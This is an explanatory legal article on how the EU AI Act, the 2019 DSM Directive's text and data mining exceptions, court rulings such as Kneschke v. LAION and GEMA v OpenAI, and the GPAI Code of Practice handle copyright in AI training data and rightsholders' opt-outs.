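# Copyright and text and data mining in the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2025

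## How copyright came into the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Two short provisions in it concern copyright. They apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning any company or body that places such a model on the EU market. A GPAI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Each provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

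Both duties rely on the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (DSM Directive), which lets people copy works for automated analysis. The owners of those works can opt out, unless the copying is for scientific research. AI developers took this as permission to train on the open web. Many rightsholders (the people and companies that own copyright or a related right in a work) replied that nobody had chatbots or image generators in mind in 2019.

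### Copying and the two mining exceptions

Copyright gives a rightsholder control over reproduction, the making of copies. Under EU law, even a temporary or partial copy can need permission. A company that assembles training data makes copies at several points. Its crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, downloads pages to the company's servers. Engineers strip out formatting and duplicates and store the cleaned text, and the training software then loads that text into memory piece by piece. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that training itself may also involve reproduction.

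In recital 8 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), the DSM Directive, European Union legislators noted that automated analysis can involve copying, for example when a miner normalises data (converts it to a uniform format). Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide courts in reading it but create no duties of their own. Anyone may analyse mere facts, and an earlier directive already permitted some temporary copies, but only under conditions that a miner might not meet. Without an exception, a miner needed permission from the owner of each work, which may mean millions of owners for a dataset drawn from the web.

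The directive introduced two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), one for research in Article 3 and a general one in Article 4. Article 2(2) defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
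|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, public libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Access | The miner must have lawful access to the work | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes, expressly and in an appropriate manner |
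| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | The directive does not override them |
| Keeping the copies | In secure storage, for research, including the checking of results | For as long as the mining requires |

The access condition is easy to meet on the open web, because the recitals treat freely available online content as lawfully accessible. It matters more for articles behind a paywall. For other content, whether a commercial developer may mine it depends on whether the rightsholder has opted out, also called reserving rights. Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate opt-out for content published online, and recital 18 lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of such means.

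A company cannot easily rely on the research exception instead. A research organisation must either operate not for profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a business with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. It can still partner with private firms. The German case Kneschke v. LAION, about a non-profit's image dataset, later tested the limits of the exception.

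### From an obscure exception to a dispute over money

In 2019 the European Union's legislators were worried mainly about science. Researchers who had paid for journal subscriptions could find that the licence forbade mining, and the legislators feared for Europe's competitive position in research. The Commission's original proposal of 2016 contained only the research exception. Legislators added the general exception during the negotiations because, according to recital 18, businesses and public bodies were already mining data to provide government services, make complex business decisions and develop "new applications or technologies", and could not be sure that their copies were legal. Public argument over the directive centred on other articles, above all the one that made video and social platforms liable for what their users upload.

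Such mining seldom competed with the works mined. A firm that counted words in news articles to spot a trend in consumer prices, for example, was not selling news articles itself. Generative AI changed this because it produces text, images and music. A model trained on illustrations can supply a picture that a publisher would otherwise have paid an illustrator to make.

Article 4 leaves it to rightsholders to opt out, and this then began to matter a great deal. If a rightsholder does nothing, the exception applies and the developer owes nothing. Recital 17 says member states should not provide compensation for uses under the TDM exceptions. The legislators reasoned that any harm would be minimal because only scientific and heritage institutions can use the research exception. They offered no comparable reason for free commercial use. A rightsholder who opts out regains the power to refuse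 or to charge, but if a photographer opts out in 2023, a dataset compiled in 2021 may already contain their work.

By 2023, rightsholders wanted developers to ask permission before copying their works, and to pay for them. They also wanted developers to disclose which works they had used. Outsiders could not tell, which made it hard for rightsholders to exercise a right to refuse or to sue. Developers wanted to keep relying on the general exception. They resisted itemised disclosure, arguing that they could not identify the owners of everything they had scraped and that the make-up of a training set was a trade secret.

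### The drafting of Article 53

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use and had no rule on copyright in training data. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its own version in December 2022, according to the chronology of the legal publisher Chambers. ChatGPT had then been public for about a week. The Council's text did not deal with copyright in training data either.

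The European Parliament added copyright to the draft AI Act in spring 2023, while it was still working on its position. IFACCA's *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), a note from the international federation of arts councils, described the amendment that May as a duty to disclose any copyright materials used for training, which was more than the amendment required. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The clause was in Article 28b(4), according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), and applied to providers of foundation models (Parliament's term for large models adaptable to many tasks) that went into generative AI. It required them to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law", as quoted in Mondaq's *First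 step toward EU regulation on artificial intelligence*. A summary is much less than a list of works, and the two camps argued over the difference for the next two years.

Parliament, Council and Commission reached a political deal on the whole Act in December 2023. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, traces the obligations on GPAI providers to the final stage of negotiation, when concern was growing that generative AI would affect the protection and pay of creators. The result is Article 53(1), which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces. Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs made under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires them to publish "a sufficiently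 detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers.

Parliament's phrase "sufficiently detailed" survived. Most of what surrounded it changed, and the changes did not all favour the same side.

Parliament's version required a summary of training data "protected under copyright law", while the final text refers only to "content". Parliament's wording would have obliged providers to separate protected from unprotected material. That is nearly impossible for a dataset scraped from the web, because copyright arises without registration, it normally expires seventy years after the author's death, and no complete register records who owns what. The final wording removes the need for this separation and extends the summary to everything providers used, including public-domain and licensed material.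 Rightsholders therefore get a broader summary, but the requirement no longer refers specifically to their works.

The final text gave the AI Office the task of defining "sufficiently detailed" by referring to a template that the Office would provide. Parliament's clause had not assigned this task to anyone, so each provider would initially have judged for itself. The legislators offered some guidance in recital 107 but ended their negotiation without fixing how much a provider must reveal, which left the dispute to the Commission.

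Parliament's clause did not include the copyright policy required by point (c), which is probably the most important addition. Before it, a publisher could sue for infringement in a national court if a crawler ignored its opt-out, but often had little evidence of what the crawler had taken. Now a public authority could ask the provider how it handles opt-outs in general. Recital 106 extends the expectation of such a policy to training outside the EU. The obligations also apply to all GPAI providers, whereas Parliament's clause covered only the makers of models for generative AI.

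Parliament had opened its clause with the words "without prejudice to" copyright legislation. The final Act includes the same principle in a recital, available in full in DATUREX's *Recital 108*. The Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules, and the AI Office is to check that providers have a policy and a summary without making a "work-by-work assessment" of their training data. The Office can therefore find a provider's policy inadequate, but it does not rule on whether the provider infringed the copyright in a given novel. A novelist who wants damages must still go to court.

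### Recital 105 and the doubts about Article 4

Article 53 requires providers to respect opt-outs from data mining, and Recital 105 gives the reasoning (European Commission, *Recital 105*). Developing large generative models requires vast amounts of text, images and video, and developers may use text and data mining extensively to retrieve and analyse this material. Any use of protected content needs the rightsholder's authorisation unless an exception applies. The DSM Directive provides such exceptions, but rightsholders can opt out unless the mining is for scientific research. A provider that wants to mine works whose rightsholders have opted out must therefore get their authorisation.

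The recital implies that a provider may use a work if nobody has opted out. Article 53(1)(c) supports that reading, since a duty to honour Article 4 opt-outs would have little point if Article 4 had no bearing on GPAI models. However, the recital links TDM to the "retrieval and analysis" of content and does not equate the whole of training with TDM. The AI Act also left the wording of Article 4 unchanged, and what legislators believed about the directive in 2024 is weak evidence of what legislators decided in 2019.

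Those who deny that Article 4 was meant for generative AI start from the fact that the directive is more than three years older than ChatGPT. In an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Magdalena Serafin concedes that the legislators may not have fully anticipated the effect of large language models on works published online, though she still reads the exception as covering scraping for AI training. The timing alone is a weak argument, because laws routinely apply to later inventions and the legislators expressly called for "future-proof" rules in recital 3.

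The definition of text and data mining gives the sceptics more support. Mining must aim to generate information, and recital 8 links it to gaining new knowledge and discovering new trends. On the narrow reading, a company that trains a model to write stories wants to use the way authors express themselves, which copyright protects, and has little interest in information about their books. Defenders of the wide reading answer that training is an automated analysis of text that extracts statistical patterns, and that the definition covers "any" such technique, whatever the miner later does with the patterns.

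The general exception must also meet the three-step test, a limit on copyright exceptions that recital 6 of the directive restates. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. One objection is that the general exception fails this test if models flood the market with substitutes for the works that trained them. The directive alone does not readily answer this objection, because its finding of minimal harm covers only scientific research.

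The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority on what the directive means, and its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, was still pending in December 2026. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the judges to be cautious. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose proposed solutions do not bind the Court, favoured the wide reading. In his view, the exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also rejected the argument from the three-step test. However, he regarded the training questions as hypothetical in that case and warned that he would sometimes express only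 a provisional view on such matters.

In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called the existing framework, including the AI Act, insufficient to address the licensing and infringement problems that generative AI raises. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* defends the 2019 exceptions as a balance between protection and innovation, but announces a review of the DSM Directive that will examine the exceptions' impact and current relevance.

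### Open models, dates and fines

Article 53(2) exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, from the technical documentation that points (a) and (b) require, unless the model has systemic risk. All providers must still produce the copyright policy and the training-data summary. This makes sense because publishing a model's parameters does not reveal whose works were used to train it.

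The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the two copyright duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Clifford Chance, *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to its help desk for the Act. In May 2026 negotiators agreed on amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, which kept this date (IP and Legal Filings, *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

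Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider before it decides. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

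## Kneschke v. LAION and later rulings: is training text and data mining, and which opt-outs count?

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, had pictures on the website of a stock photo agency whose terms of use prohibited automated downloading and scraping. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit association for AI research, downloaded one of them while building LAION-5B, a public dataset of images paired with captions that anyone can use to train image generators. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, LAION collected more than 5.85 billion pairs from publicly accessible sources.

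The text beside a picture on the web may be a file name or an advertising slogan, and a model trained on it would learn to match images with the wrong words. LAION therefore used an already trained model to check whether each caption described its picture. Kneschke sued over the copy that LAION made for this check. *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the digital policy organisation Open Future, points out that this copy was used to build a dataset, not to train a model. Anything the courts said about training therefore went beyond the facts of the case.

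### The two Hamburg rulings

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It accepted that LAION's reproduction of his photograph would ordinarily infringe his copyright, but found that Germany's version of the research exception covered it. LAION had no commercial purpose, gave the dataset away and meant it to help other researchers. The exception applied even though someone might later use the dataset to train a commercial model. According to Hogan Lovells, the judges stressed that they were deciding only whether LAION could download the photograph to compare it with its description.

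Rightsholders cannot opt out of the research exception, so the agency's terms did not affect the result. The judges still discussed whether the terms were machine-readable, which would matter under the general exception. They said that what counts as machine-readable depends on the state of technology, and that an opt-out in ordinary language may be enough because programs can now process it. On that view, a company that had copied the same photograph for a commercial dataset would probably have lost.

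On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal but disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court applied the research exception because LAION had followed a systematic and verifiable process aimed at generating knowledge. It also classed later AI training with the dataset as applied research. Companies could use the dataset too, but LAION had made it available to everyone.

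The court also applied the general exception. It held that LAION's software had already carried out an automated analysis to obtain information when it matched images with texts and entered the results in the dataset, even though any training came later. The judges also refused to limit the exception to traditional data analysis because they thought this would defeat the legislators' aim of enabling machine learning. This reasoning is the clearest statement in the case that training can fall under the exception.

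The research part of the ruling is of limited use to commercial developers. LAION-5B contains links to images rather than the image files, so a company training on it must download the images itself. Those downloads are new reproductions, and the company will normally need the general exception to cover them, so it must check for opt-outs.

Hogan Lovells lists Kneschke v. LAION as pending before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. As a court of last instance, the Federal Court must in principle refer any unclear question about the two EU exceptions to the EU's Court of Justice if it needs the answer to decide the case. It could avoid the question about opt-outs by upholding the judgment on the research exception alone.

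### Is training text and data mining?

The argument for treating training as TDM is that the software automatically processes texts or images and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the patterns in them. The DSM Directive's definition of TDM names patterns as one kind of information that TDM can produce. The argument also requires that the three-step test, which protects a work's normal exploitation and the rightsholder's legitimate interests, does not exclude training. If all of this holds, a developer may train on any lawfully accessible work whose owner has not opted out.

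Open Future wrote in December 2025 that EU courts had so far consistently treated the use of works for AI training as a form of TDM. In Hungary, the Budapest Court of Appeal had already placed large-scale web scraping and indexing under the general TDM exception, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. However, scraping and indexing are not training, and neither was LAION's caption check.

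In a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and artists' organisations, legal scholar Tim Dornis and computer scientist Sebastian Stober disputed that generative training is TDM just because it finds patterns. They argue that conventional mining extracts information contained in a work, whereas generative training also takes in its expression, meaning the choice and arrangement of words or the composition of an image. The way language models are trained gives this argument some support. A model predicts the next word of an existing text, and the software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the author actually wrote more likely. The author's choice of words therefore guides the training, whereas a journalist's style is irrelevant to a program that only counts how often newspapers mention inflation.

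Even so, the distinction is hard to find in the directive. A statistical regularity in how people write is information about their texts, and the definition does not limit mining to facts or ideas. Ordinary mining also copies a work's expression in full before analysing it, which is why miners needed an exception. Dornis and Stober have a stronger argument when they appeal to what the legislators had in mind in 2019. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, also looks for limits in the exceptions themselves.

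Some defenders of AI developers go further and argue that training needs no exception. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training does not in itself reproduce works, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. They concede that more evidence on the technical steps would be valuable. Even if they are right, the exception would still matter, because developers usually copy works to assemble the dataset, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, notes.

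Models can also memorise works, which weakens the claim that they contain only patterns. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had returned largely verbatim in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled mainly for GEMA, holding that the lyrics were present in the models' parameters, that this was a reproduction, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

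The Munich court accepted that the TDM exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a training dataset, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model. It reasoned that retaining a whole text goes beyond analysing it and harms the rightsholder's ability to exploit the work. A developer could therefore collect its data legally and still end up with an infringing model. It would also have difficulty predicting which works the model will retain, although a model is more likely to retain lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites than a blog post that appears on one.

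The last objection is that generated works compete with human ones. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* treats outputs that replace the originals as relevant to the three-step test because they affect normal exploitation, although this substitution is not in itself infringement. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* also argues that the test matters for generative AI.

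This objection does not apply equally to all models. Speech recognition software may be trained on the same recordings as a voice generator without competing with any narrator. If courts considered the effects of outputs, the exception would cover one developer and not the other, even though both had made identical copies. A developer would also have to judge the legality of its copying by what customers later do with the model. But the three-step test is about economic harm, and it would have little effect if courts ignored the most obvious source of that harm.

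### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

Advocate General Szpunar addressed these arguments in a case that was mainly about other issues. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, complains that Google's chatbot Gemini copied its articles, including a 2023 article about a singer who hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide that the article had not mentioned. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two of them about training. Mezei and colleagues called the reference "factually murky".

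Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible for two reasons, according to the Court's press release (CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)). First, nobody had shown that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. Second, Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a right related to copyright that protects the online use of news publications, and Szpunar did not regard training as online use. The company had confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles.

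Szpunar answered the questions anyway, for completeness. Unlike Bonadio and Guadamuz, he considers that using works for training involves reproduction, but he concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports two limits. Developers may not collect works from plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs.

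Szpunar applied each part of the three-step test and found no obstacle. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) indexes the opinion's claims about markets. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. He also notes that copyright does not protect against competition as such, and that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. Copyright law has long supported the point about competition, since a crime novelist may take readers from an older rival without infringing copyright. The lost licence fees are harder to assess. If every lost fee counted as a conflict with normal exploitation, hardly any exception could survive, but losing revenue from a market that already exists is more than a theoretical loss.

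Schrepel argues that much of this lacks evidence. He counted 34 points out of 239 that make a claim about the market, 18 of which cite nothing, though he does not say this makes them wrong. He mainly criticises Szpunar's belief that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news. Szpunar himself records that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may also affect how a publisher's site appears in search results. Opt-outs in general are worth less if rightsholders lose readers by using them.

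Szpunar proposes a separate test for chatbot answers. An answer may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on scraping, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Bare facts remain free to use. According to Rijo, Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets the test. Treating answers separately from training partly answers the objection about competition, because a publisher could act against an answer that replaces its article even where the training was legal. It does not help an illustrator who loses work to new images that copy none of hers.

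Szpunar may still refine his views on the hypothetical questions, including whether EU copyright protects against training outside the Union. The judges need not follow his opinion, but AFP's *IA* (2026) reported that the Court usually follows its advocates general and that a judgment was about six months away. If the Court follows Szpunar, it will reject the training questions as inadmissible. The judgment would then leave open whether training is TDM, and the opinion would remain the most detailed guidance from Luxembourg until another case arrives.

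### What "machine-readable" means

Developers who rely on the general exception must know which opt-outs count. Of the forms that have reached the courts or the Advocate General, robots.txt is the easiest case. Crawlers have long checked this file automatically, and Cornelißen reports that Szpunar named it as a common means of opting out, along with Google-Extended, a control that Google provides for use in robots.txt. However, a photographer such as Kneschke cannot edit the file on an agency's website. The file specifies which pages each company's crawler may visit, but traditionally it cannot limit what the company does with a page after fetching it. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, a site can allow one use and refuse the other only if the company offers a control such as Google-Extended.

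It is harder to decide whether a sentence in a website's terms of use counts as an opt-out. Rightsholders can point to recital 18 of the DSM Directive, which mentions terms and conditions, but the Hamburg Higher Regional Court found the agency's sentence ineffective. The sentence prohibited access by automated programs and activities such as indexing, scraping and caching. The site had published it under the heading "Usage" in plain English or German prose, as ordinary terms are, and it also appeared in the site's source code.

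The court accepted that the law prescribes no particular format, but it held that software must be able to interpret an opt-out well enough to exclude the content automatically. No program could do that with such a sentence in 2021. The sentence also didn't mention text and data mining, so a reader had to infer that it covered mining.

The judges drew this test largely from the explanatory memorandum to the German law, which says that it must be possible to mine online content automatically. Open Future concedes that the directive's recitals contain no equivalent passage, but thinks the German reading fits the purpose of the requirement. A developer that copies from millions of websites cannot have a lawyer read the terms of each. LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of error. Taken literally, that standard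 would invalidate almost any opt-out written in prose, since even people disagree about what a ban on "caching" covers.

The Amsterdam District Court had ruled similarly in late 2024 in DPG Media v. HowardsHome. By Open Future's account, it held that Article 4(3) does not impose a single technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the opt-out. The Danish Maritime and Commercial Court was far more generous to rightsholders in October 2025, holding that a ban on scraping or data mining could be an appropriate opt-out even in a privacy or data policy on a public web page. Neither case concerned AI training.

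The Danish approach spares rightsholders any technical work, but it means the "machine-readable" requirement excludes very little. Software can load the text of almost any web page, so nearly every written objection online would qualify. A crawler would also have to search a site's policies for an objection that the owner could word in any way and put anywhere. Mondaq contrasts two views of the opt-out, as a declaration to people and as a protocol for machines, and puts Hamburg and Amsterdam on opposite sides. That contrast fits the Regional Court's remarks of 2024, but the Higher Regional Court has since moved Hamburg much closer to Amsterdam.

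The two Hamburg courts differed partly because they assessed the technology at different dates. The Regional Court considered AI's ability to interpret text at the time of its ruling, whereas the Higher Regional Court considered what software could do in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy. Using the later date would be unfair to LAION, which could not have obeyed an opt-out that no available program could process. But the choice of 2021 also limits the ruling. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about identical events in 2025, because language models that can extract meaning from ordinary text were widely available by then.

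An opt-out on a website may therefore have been ineffective in 2021 and valid a few years later, even if its wording stayed the same. This also affects the use of old datasets, because each download makes a new copy. If a company had used LAION-5B's list of addresses to download Kneschke's photograph in 2025, a judge following the Higher Regional Court's reasoning would assess the agency's terms by the technology of 2025.

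No court has said when the change took place, or which machine sets the standard. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar would accept terms of use as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. A language model may be able to interpret a sentence that the simple crawler collecting the pages cannot, and running the model on every site costs money. A small research firm could plausibly say it cannot afford this, but a company that sells a language model for reading contracts would find it harder to argue that its software cannot read a website's terms.

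## The copyright policy and the Code of Practice

The copyright policy that Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires has to be in place before a court rules on an opt-out. A court does that only after a developer has copied the work and the rightsholder has sued.

The AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy is separate from the duty not to infringe copyright. A provider that never draws up a policy breaches the Act even if it has licensed everything it trains on and infringed no one's copyright. Having a careful policy doesn't rule out infringement either, since the provider's crawler may still copy a photograph it should have skipped.

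The article gives little detail about how good a policy must be. Because it refers to state-of-the-art technologies, a policy that was adequate in 2025 may become inadequate as software improves. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily, supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that providers who sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance in some other way.

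The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states at the outset that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Only the courts can interpret that law, and each member state has implemented the directives in its own legislation. Signatories must therefore check the national rules before they copy anything in a member state. If adherence did count as compliance, the Code would give developers a defence to infringement claims, one that no legislature had enacted.

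### Training outside the EU

Recital 106 of the AI Act would extend the duty to have a copyright policy to training outside the EU, so that nobody gains an advantage from "lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union". Product safety law works the same way, since a toy sold in Europe must meet European standards wherever it was made.

The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais raises two objections in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. First, the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot create rights or duties, and Article 53(1)(c) does not mention training abroad. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes the same mismatch between recital and article. Second, copyright is territorial. A photographer who relies on German copyright must show that copying took place in Germany. If a company downloads her pictures and trains its model entirely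 in Singapore, Singaporean law governs those copies, and releasing the finished model in Europe involves no further mining. Quintais finds it odd to penalise a provider for breaking copyright rules that never applied to it.

Other scholars defend the recital. Quintais cites Abbamonte, who calls the duty a "market entry requirement", and Rosati, who argues that EU law can cover copying abroad if it was essential to a model that people use in the EU. Quintais replies that EU law treats mining and the release of a model as different acts. The market-entry argument is stronger, because the EU can set conditions for products sold on its territory without changing the reach of copyright. But the legislators did not write such a condition into the article. They required a policy for complying with "Union law", so the duty still depends on what Union law covers.

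The dispute is narrower if the crawler visits websites in Europe. Another scholar, Peukert, would apply the duty where a provider scraped sites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright principles already lead to much the same result, because such scraping has a clear link to EU territory. Either approach would help a French newspaper with servers in Paris more than a French illustrator whose portfolio is hosted on an American platform.

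The Court of Justice may not soon settle how copyright law applies to AI training outside the EU. At the hearing in Like Company v Google, Google argued that Hungarian law could not reach training elsewhere, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Szpunar discusses training outside the EU only among the questions he considers hypothetical.

The Code partly avoids the problem, but only for providers that sign it. Its crawling commitments have no geographical limit, so a signatory promises to obey robots.txt even when its crawler runs from Singapore. Quintais, commenting on the first draft, called this approach "voluntary extraterritoriality" and preferred it to relying on the recital.

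### The five measures

The copyright chapter distinguishes between what signatories commit to do and what they are merely encouraged to do.

| Measure | Commitment | Encouragement only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Set out the policy in a single document, keep it up to date, implement it and make someone responsible for it | Publish a summary of the policy |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Do not bypass paywalls or other technical protection; do not crawl sites that courts or authorities in the EU or European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | None |
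| 1.3 Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable protocols; publish information about crawlers and notify rightsholders of changes | Help to develop standards; ensure that an opt-out from training does not directly harm a site's indexing in the signatory's own search engine |
| 1.4 Outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe by reproducing training content; prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use | None |
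| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact point; accept complaints electronically and deal with them within a reasonable time | None |

The measures that the Code only encourages matter a great deal to rightsholders. A publisher can hardly tell whether a provider is following its copyright policy if the publisher cannot read it. The Code also does not guarantee that a publisher can opt out without losing visitors from the provider's search engine.

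Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to build in safeguards against infringing outputs and to ban infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models must also build in safeguards, but instead of a ban in their terms they need only warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. A signatory could keep these commitments and still infringe. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from reciting song lyrics is a safeguard against infringing outputs, but it doesn't remove lyrics retained in the model's parameters, which the Munich court in GEMA v OpenAI held to be an unlawful reproduction in themselves.

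The signatory itself handles complaints under Measure 1.5, which are about breaches of the Code. It may disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that repeats one from the same rightsholder that it has already answered.

### From the drafts to the final text

The first draft, of November 2024, was stricter on signatories that used other people's datasets. According to Quintais, they would have committed to carrying out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset, including on whether the supplier had respected opt-outs. He saw this as a way to close a major gap in the AI Act, which places no copyright duties on organisations such as LAION or Common Crawl, a non-profit that scrapes the web, when they only supply data. By the third draft, in March 2025, this had become a commitment to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that gathered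 the data had obeyed robots.txt.

The final text of July 2025 contains neither commitment. It notes only that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped. Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that a signatory runs or that others run on its behalf. A signatory can therefore train on an existing public dataset without checking how the dataset's makers treated opt-outs, though it would still risk a lawsuit.

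The rule on pirate sites also became narrower. The first draft referred to the piracy watch lists of public authorities wherever the provider was established, which Quintais took to include countries outside the EU. The final version counts only decisions by European courts and authorities. The first draft also devoted a measure to transparency about the copyright policy. In the final version, signatories commit to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, but not the policy or a summary of it.

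The wording on opt-outs became firmer. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office publishes third draft of EU AI Act-related general-purpose AI* (2025) notes that the third draft distinguished robots.txt from other machine-readable protocols. Signatories only had to make their "best efforts" on the other protocols. The final text drops that qualification and commits signatories to identify and comply with them. But a protocol now counts only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state-of-the-art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. The strength of the commitment therefore depends on how many protocols meet these criteria.

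Rightsholders and some AI companies were dissatisfied with the Code. A coalition of rightsholders' organisations criticised it in a joint statement that July, and AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, later described the signatories' obligations as already limited. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google signed but said it was worried about the effect of the EU's AI rules on innovation. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach.

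The Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 names in April 2026 to 21 in September. Most of the firms that dropped off were little known, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI remained. Meta was still absent, as were Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Providers that refuse to sign are still legally required to have a copyright policy. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission confirms that the AI Office supervises all providers, whether or not they have signed. Meta and xAI must therefore show by other means that they have an adequate copyright policy.

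### One photograph and four places to look

Suppose a photographer does not want AI companies to train on the pictures on her website. She blocks their crawlers in robots.txt, marks each image file as closed to data mining and adds a sentence to her terms of use. Several bloggers have reposted one of the pictures.

A signatory's crawler must read a site's robots.txt file and stay away from the pages it blocks. Rightsholders need to know which crawlers to name in the file, so signatories must publish information about their crawlers and offer automatic notifications of changes.

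The mark in the image file is less certain to work. Many picture agencies use metadata fields defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC and a partner organisation, the PLUS Coalition, created one specifically for data mining. A signatory must obey this field only if the protocol passes the Code's test of recognition. Picture agencies would say it does, but EU-level discussions have not produced agreement. A crawler also has to download at least part of the file before it can read the metadata inside, and the signatory would then have to discard what it had downloaded.

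Measure 1.3 does not require the crawler to act on an opt-out sentence in a website's terms of use, because the sentence is not a protocol. However, the measure also preserves the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", and a court may decide that current software could have interpreted the sentence. The signatory would then have infringed copyright despite following the Code.

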